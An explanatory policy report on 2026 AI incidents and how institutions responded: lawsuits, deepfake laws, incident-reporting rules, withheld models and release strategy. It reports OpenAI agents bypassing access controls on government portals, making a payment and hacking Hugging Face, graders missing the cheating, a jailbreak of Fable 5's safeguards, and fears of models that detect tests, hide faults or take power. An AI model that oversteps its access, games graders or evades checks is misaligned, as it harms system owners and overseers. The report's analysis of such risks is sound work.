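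Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. The courts have not yet decided the cases. Unlike parental controls, a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents.

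### Sexual deepfakes

The word "deepfake" dates from late 2017, when a Reddit user began posting pornographic videos with actresses' faces added by software. A journalist exposed the videos within weeks, and Reddit banned them in February 2018. In July 2019 Virginia made sharing such videos a crime. That September Deeptrace, a company that tracked deepfakes, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96 per cent of them pornographic.

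People had noticed, traced and named the harm years before image generators became easy to use, but it still grew. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers and planned to publish the model later, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the first release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). By late 2023 pupils at American schools were making fake nude pictures of their classmates.

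The US Take It Down Act became law in May 2025, seven and a half years after the first pornographic deepfake videos appeared. It makes publishing sexual deepfakes of people without their consent a crime, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain had banned sharing them in January 2024. It passed a law against making them in June 2025, but the ban did not take effect until February 2026.

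Over the New Year, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, asked it to undress women and children in photographs on the social network X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, regulators in Britain and the EU opened investigations, and X restricted the tool within about two weeks. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards still got sexualised pictures in most attempts. The episode also prompted a ban on AI systems that make such images without consent, which the EU added in the agreement that delayed parts of its AI Act.

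This harm was unusually easy to notice, and hardly anyone defended it. The early laws punished people who shared pictures, but did little to stop a company from offering a tool that made millions of them.

### Agents that OpenAI had not released

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, broke into the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs public health insurance. It was working on a question about Australian medical spending and had failed to get non-public data from a government institute. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

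Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents the government gave parliament. The agent entered the portal on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. It emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, at an address for tips from the public. Staff there opened the email about 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI has apologised for the breach and for its slow response.

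Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page by mid-October. Most happened in May or June, but OpenAI found or disclosed them only months later. One model bypassed the access controls of a government website to download 24 years of data on hospital beds. On 26 June, another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online, and OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

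Outsiders sometimes disclosed problems before the company did. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident. Later that month it published a framework for disclosing such cases, calling its earlier practice "ad hoc". The framework is voluntary, as Forlini (2026) points out in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, so the company can still choose not to disclose a case.

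The Medicare agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Australians were therefore exposed to an unreleased system that they had no chance to become familiar with. A company can withhold a model from its customers, as several did in 2026, and still expose other people's computers to it. OpenAI has since cut its models off from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring to all such runs.

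Laws now require some incidents to be reported, but they fit these cases badly. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives a provider five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The reports go to regulators, not the public, and posts on an abandoned wiki don't fit neatly into any of the categories. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour reporting deadline from 2027.

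All these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident. A five-day rule could have cut OpenAI's 29-day delay in telling Australia, but only a duty to monitor would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found out.

In November 2026 the Australian government announced an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies that fail to report quickly or to allow independent checks. The reporting duty would cover "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with a developer's intentions, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Legislation is due in 2027. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where qualified testers would come from, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

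### How long each step took

The times below run from the first known harm or, for GPT-2 and ChatGPT, from release.

| Episode | Notice | Product change | Binding rule | Measured improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | no strong evidence of misuse after 9 months | none | none | none to measure |
| ChatGPT (November 2022) | 4 months (Italian order) | 5 months | 32 months (EU duties) | none |
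| Flattering GPT-4o (April 2025) | 3 days | 3 to 5 days | none | fewer flattering answers in OpenAI's tests |
| Young users (February 2024) | 8 months (first lawsuit) | 8 to 21 months | 22 months (California) | better answers in OpenAI's tests |
| Sexual deepfakes (late 2017) | about 1 month | about 3 months (Reddit ban) | 20 months (Virginia), 7½ years (US federal) | none |
| Medicare breach (June 2026) | 54 days (OpenAI), 83 days (Australia told) | within 4 months | planned for 2027 | none |

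Companies changed products faster than governments changed laws. OpenAI also responded faster to the flattery in its GPT-4o update than to the harm to young users, although it could change ChatGPT just as easily in both cases. Millions of people saw the flattery at once and joked about it online. Teenagers in distress were alone with the chatbot, and the evidence stayed in private conversations until parents found it. OpenAI holds those conversations, so it could have looked for the pattern earlier.

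The last column lists only two improvements, both of them changes in a model's answers, measured by the company that makes the model. By the stricter test of whether fewer people were hurt, none of these episodes is yet a complete case of societal learning.

### Did repetition dull the response?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the phrase "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The joints of the shuttle's booster rockets were sealed with rubber rings, which were not designed to sustain any damage. In 1981 engineers found that hot gas had eroded one. They studied it, concluded that there was a margin of safety and kept flying. Each time a shuttle came back with damaged seals, they expanded the range of damage they considered acceptable. In Vaughan's account,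 hardly anybody broke the rules, and people noticed the warning every time, but their careful analysis made it seem normal.

This differs from habituation, and better monitoring does not remove the danger, since NASA's detection probability for damaged seals was close to 1.

Normalization cannot explain most of what happened at OpenAI in May and June 2026, because the company did not know about those incidents at the time and so could not have grown used to them. Something similar may have happened in training, though. Other AI models grade a model's work, and in the hospital-bed case the grader did not consistently mark the break-in as a problem. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, argued that when a scoring program misses successful cheating, it rewards the cheating, and the model then cheats more often.

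Once the incidents became public, repeated incidents seem to have led to a stronger response. That July, OpenAI's models had escaped its control and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The disclosure page followed, then the wider monitoring, and the Medicare breach led Australia to propose a law. Most of this happened within four months.

There are also signs that people are becoming less alarmed by AI failures. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised OpenAI for pausing an internal deployment to build safeguards, but wrote of such failures that "We have become numb to all this." Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*, reported that Altman said in October that more incidents would come out, none as severe as those already public. That may be true and reassuring, but it makes the worst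 incidents so far the standard for judging new ones.

A better standard is one the company set beforehand. OpenAI's risk policy defines a "critical" level of hacking ability. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), one expert said that on a plain reading the Hugging Face attack met that definition, since the models had worked alone over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. Another thought the wording was vague enough to dispute. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about it but promised a technical report. If the company decides the attack fell short, it should explain what would have qualified. Rewriting the definition first would look much like the engineers' revision of the margin for the seals.

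### A review at the hundredth patient

Utah has tried to settle such questions in advance. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments.

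This is staged release in the strict sense, with somebody reviewing every early case so that errors can be found even if no patient complains. The number of cases limits how much each stage can reveal. If doctors find no serious errors in 100 patients, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3 per cent. After 500 clean cases the limit falls to about 0.6 per cent, which is probably good enough for acne cream but would be alarming for heart drugs. Besides a set number of patients, the pilot needs a rule for how many errors would stop it.

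ChatGPT answers medical questions for far more people without an equivalent check. OpenAI could hardly have a doctor read every answer, but it could commission a review of a random sample before releasing each new version and publish the error rate.

### Asking the public how a chatbot should behave

AI companies have also held public deliberations. In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Huang, Siddarth, Lovitt and colleagues (2024) describe the result in *Collective Constitutional AI*. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training the chatbot. About half of its ideas matched those in Anthropic's own constitution, but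 the public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people.

Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models were equally good at language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a standard test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. So people with no special expertise had written usable rules.

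Anthropic did not adopt the public's constitution, but when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, encouraging respect for disability rights. That is a small result for 38,252 votes, but it is easier to trace than anything NanoJury UK achieved. Because Anthropic ran the exercise and controlled the product, it could act on the results without persuading a ministry, though it could also have ignored them. Most participants had little experience of chatbots when they voted, so this was learning by deliberation more than by exposure.

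### Evidence before rules

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the dangers of the most powerful AI models, arguing that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had complained that there was little evidence of mass casualties from AI. Requiring such evidence has obvious appeal, since regulating imaginary harms wastes money and may block useful products.

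Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding evidence before regulating can prevent anyone from getting it. Companies hold most of the information about what their systems do and have little reason to publish the damaging parts. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong with its Bing chatbot. Lawyers even advise engineers not to write down dangers, because the memo may be used in court. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a good record can precede a disaster. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before the one on which it broke apart. If legislators wait for proof, they will lack it because they haven't passed the rules that would produce it.

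Casper and colleagues propose treating two kinds of regulation differently. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, and weak evidence can be a fair reason to postpone them. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks, monitor use, protect whistleblowers and report incidents. Weak evidence is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they help produce the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 such measures and found that in February 2025, only the EU, among the seven jurisdictions compared, had enacted a requirement to report incidents.

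The argument against acting early is that rules written without experience work badly. The EU had to change its 2021 draft because the drafters had only considered AI with fixed uses. It also set a start date for its high-risk rules before the standards existed. Thresholds based on computing power measure danger poorly, as Casper and colleagues concede. They think a badly set threshold for registration would at worst create some unnecessary paperwork, which is a little optimistic. The reporting duties in the EU and California are also process rules, and they worked badly in the wiki case and, for California's, probably in the Medicare portal case. A company that complies with a badly drafted duty can also appear more open than it is.

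An imperfect reporting rule is easy to amend, and the people amending it will know more by then. The two sides also agree on more than their argument suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote as critics of acting on speculative risks, themselves want compulsory reporting of adverse events. Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047. The new law dropped most of SB 1047's direct limits on developers but kept its requirements for published safety plans and incident reports, along with its protection for whistleblowers.

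Legislators still need experience to decide what a company must report. Australia's proposal covers an agent that enters a government portal while looking up statistics and injures nobody, a case few legislators would have thought to include before 2026. If companies had been under a general duty to look for unauthorised access and report it that June, Australia could have started work on its law the same month.

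## AI models withheld from the public in 2026

Events in 2026 provided a real alternative to compare with early public release. Anthropic gave a powerful model to selected organisations but not the public, and the US government restricted access to other models for a few weeks.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic began using Claude Mythos inside the company on 24 February 2026. The model was better than almost any human expert at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. On 7 April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to release this version, Mythos Preview, to the public. The company gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was for them to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model.

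Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Years of public use had not revealed either flaw, and the programs' makers learned of them through a model that the public could not use.

Finding flaws was much easier than fixing them. Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. It had reported 530 serious flaws to those maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The Cloud Security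 Alliance, an industry association, counted flaws of every severity and found that maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 reported to them, or about 6 per cent.

Meanwhile, businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on sale, had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were repairing their own code, so they did not have to wait for a volunteer to fix it. This comparison favours release, because many defenders could do useful work with a model anyone could buy.

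Outsiders could check only part of Anthropic's account. The company withheld the details of unpatched flaws, which is normal practice because attackers could use them. But *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, called it "a big problem" that people had to take the company's word. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger about five months into the project. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, but the ledger listed 2,736, with 202 marked as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as fixed. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent.

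Garrity works for a company that sells data on software flaws, but anyone can repeat his count. The public could therefore know that Mythos had found many real flaws and that maintainers were struggling to keep up, but not how much safer the software had become.

### The government steps in

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5 but with safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5 went only to Glasswing partners. Public release exposed one problem within a day. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had secretly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research and backed down after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage".

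On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order gave no specific reasons.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models that were already public could identify the same flaws. The company still trained a new filter, which blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the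 controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. On 26 June, at the government's request, it limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI said that this should not become "the long-term default", and released the model to everyone on 9 July. Speaking to Axios for *Scoop* (2026), a White House official said of permission to release a model that "No such permission is required or granted", citing an executive order of 2 June that rules out compulsory licensing. Fortune (2026) reported that under the order, companies could voluntarily give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release.

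Officials acted on Fable 5 within three days of its release, far faster than the EPA acted on dicamba. But they published no standard for how dangerous a model had to be before they would restrict it, or for what would persuade them to lift the restrictions. The legal basis was also new, since the Commerce Department had previously treated remote use of software as outside its export controls, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). As in Burkina Faso, the government showed that it could halt a release, but outsiders could not tell from its decision how great the danger was.

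Later restrictions were more selective. In September OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a three-level access programme that security professionals could apply to join.

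### The case against delay

The AI Futures Project's note *Beware delaying public deployment*, written while GPT-5.6 was still restricted, argues that withholding models from the public may do more harm than good. Its author is mainly worried about an AI system seizing power for itself or for a few people who control it.

A company usually uses a new model internally before releasing it, and the model may help build its successor. If the first model has the wrong goals, it may pass them on. By the time the company tests the successor for public release, it may be able to hide its faults, influence the decision or escape. A check just before release may therefore come too late to prevent the worst outcome.

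Delaying release also widens the gap between the models a company uses and those the public has seen. Outsiders then base their views of AI on older systems and are less likely to understand new ones in time to respond. People inside the company gain an advantage over everyone else. The author guesses that programmes like Glasswing miss most of the benefits of public release, because only wide use shows what a model can do and makes society aware of it.

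The note concedes that delaying release probably reduces misuse, such as cyberattacks, over the following weeks or months. It finds the effect over one to five years unclear, since release also lets more defenders prepare. It says the biggest drawback of release may be that it helps competitors speed up their own AI research. It recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and its own internal use. It also recommends that companies with models nearly able to automate AI research release them to the public before using them for that research.

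Anthropic had been using Mythos for 105 days when the public first got Fable 5. Institutions responded to Mythos even though the public could not use it. The executive order came eight weeks after the Glasswing announcement, and Anthropic had been discussing Mythos with officials in the meantime. By comparison, the EU's duties for general-purpose AI took effect 32 months after ChatGPT's release. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the order set up a voluntary scheme and the EU passed a binding law. It is still evidence that governments can respond to products that voters are not yet using.

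### The case for defenders first

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the release of a new AI system as a game between an AI laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory first chooses whether to release the model to everyone, withhold it from everyone, or give it to the defender some weeks before the attacker gets it. The defender then races to fix software flaws before the attacker exploits them.

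An attacker has less to do than a defender, needing only to find a flaw and write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw). The defender must find the flaw and then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker can also study the released patch to work out what the flaw was.

In each seven-day round, a player attempts one step, and the chance of success depends on the player's AI model. With Mythos Preview, the estimated chances are 31 per cent for finding a flaw, 26 per cent for writing an exploit, 31 per cent for writing a patch and 37 per cent for testing it. A step that succeeds with probability p takes 1/p weeks on average, so an attacker with Mythos needs about 7.1 weeks (1/0.31 + 1/0.26). A defender with Mythos needs about 9.2 weeks to find the flaw and write and test a patch, then one more week to ship it, for a total of about 10.2.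 The same calculation with the paper's estimates for the older Claude Opus 4.6 shows why a head start matters.

| Who has which model | Attacker's exploit ready | Defender's patch shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model doubles the attacker's lead, from about one and a half weeks to three, while giving it only to the defender puts the defender ahead. The full game produces the same pattern. When both sides moved from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to Mythos, attacks became about a quarter more frequent and the defender's losses barely changed. When only the defender had Mythos, the defender's losses fell by 28 per cent. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the gap in capability between the two sides matters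 more than the level of capability they share.

For Mythos, the laboratory's best choice was a head start of 24 weeks. That figure depends on some weak inputs. Nobody can observe the weekly chances of success, so the researchers had five simulated security experts, all running on the same AI model, GPT-5.1, estimate them from test results. The researchers also chose the penalty for delay, because there was no public data on it. With one flaw in the game instead of two, the best head start fell to 12 weeks.

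The preference for some head start is more robust, as having one was the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of simulations that varied the experts' estimates. But the game assumes that attackers stay one generation behind until the laboratory releases the model. A rival's release or a theft could end the head start early, and Anthropic expected other companies to have equally capable models soon.

A head start that began with the Glasswing announcement would have lasted until 22 September. Anthropic released Fable 5 after 63 days and relied on safeguards to stop attackers from using its hacking abilities. The game leaves out this option. The game also includes at most three software flaws, whereas Mythos found thousands, which overwhelmed the people who had to fix them. Landolt and colleagues found that the speed of writing and testing patches affected the damage most. This suggests that paying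 for more maintainers might do more good than a longer delay. Anthropic offered Glasswing participants up to $100 million in free use of Mythos and gave $4 million to open-source organisations.

Landolt and colleagues want defenders to stay ahead of attackers, while the AI Futures note warns against companies getting ahead of the public. Glasswing increased both the defenders' lead over attackers and the companies' lead over the public. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the game covers 48 weeks and the note concedes that delay helps against misuse in the short term.

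### The cryptography warning

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move to those standards in several years, and now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

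This case, like the patched gap in DNA screening, comes close to society learning about a risk without public exposure. Researchers found a danger and its cause before anyone is known to have exploited it. Two large companies changed their plans and the National Security Agency (NSA) urged others to hurry, all before the public could use the models. The response was easier because a replacement already existed. Nobody can yet say whether outcomes have improved, because the move to the replacement has barely begun and the companies' promise covers only their own systems.

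The secrecy makes the discovery hard for outsiders to judge. When Anthropic found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, it published the result in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Such an attack is easy to verify, according to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), because anyone can run the code and see whether it works. In December, outsiders had to rely on officials instead. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the discovery new and valid, but the agency had learned of it from the United States through classified channels and would not name the algorithms, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

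The public got a confusing warning. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the week before the joint statement. On Monday Anthropic announced a separate, theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards, which independent cryptographers called impractical. On Wednesday the NSA called for immediate upgrades, but the same day it and two other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was. Cryptocurrency prices plunged and shares in security companies soared. Keeping the methods secret may well have been right, but it left people unable to assess the danger they were reacting to.

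The case also provides little evidence about harms that depend on how people behave. Researchers can find a weakness in an algorithm in a laboratory because it exists whether or not anyone uses a chatbot, but they could not have learned there how attached some users would become to GPT-4o. The case does not show that secrecy will last, either. The companies gave no assurance that other laboratories would not find the same weaknesses, and they pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are also looking.

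### Altman's limits and Amodei's waiting periods

In October 2026 Altman was still willing to accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. At the end of November he and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

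The two positions are compatible if the harms Altman accepts are small enough to recover from. But the November proposal would reverse the burden of proof that Brundage objected to in 2025 by requiring the developer to show that going further was safe. The limits would also apply to building more capable systems, so a company could not comply just by keeping a system off the market.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, focused on what companies do with a model before releasing it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. In November, he proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model before using it for their own AI research. Anthropic would wait 14 days as an experiment.

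Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested both waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI system, which is only slightly weaker. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered the 14-day wait so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the direction but wanted AI research paused as soon as possible while governments tried to negotiate an international slowdown.

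Amodei's waiting period partly meets the AI Futures note's condition, because it restricts internal use. It would narrow the gap between the company and the public only if the company released the model, or at least told people about it, during the wait. Anthropic announced Mythos 42 days after it started using the model, so the announcement would have fallen within a 60-day wait but not a 14-day one.

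### Do lessons from weaker models carry over?

Some lessons from the models of 2026 should apply to stronger ones. A patched flaw stays patched whatever model an attacker uses, though a stronger model may find other flaws. Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model before relying on them for models as capable as Mythos. The companies and the government now know that volunteer maintainers cannot handle thousands of reports at once, which will matter more if the next model finds more flaws.

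Predictions of what the next model can do have been less reliable. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos as it had with Opus 4.6 two browser versions earlier. In the estimates used by Landolt and colleagues, the weekly chance of writing a working exploit rose from 12 to 14 per cent between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and then to 26 per cent with Mythos. Anyone who expected the first increase to repeat would have badly underestimated the second. In July Anthropic said that its cryptographic discoveries affected no system in use, but by December its latest discoveries did. The same month the NCSC warned of another jump, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

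Lessons about a model's goals may carry over least to later models. According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), Amodei wrote in September that studying the alignment of 2023's models had felt like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Those models could not deceive people or pursue a plan consistently, so their good behaviour revealed little about systems that can. Today's models are more informative because they sometimes misbehave in these ways. But a model that can recognise a test and behave well during it could pass every check that researchers developed using earlier models.

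Companies could measure how well lessons from one model carry over to the next. Before testing a new model, they could publish a forecast based on the previous one, for example of how many flaws the new model will find or how often it will evade a monitor, and then publish the results. A simple projection from Opus 4.6 would have been wrong by a factor of ten for flaws in Firefox. An error that large would be a good reason to hold the next model back for longer.
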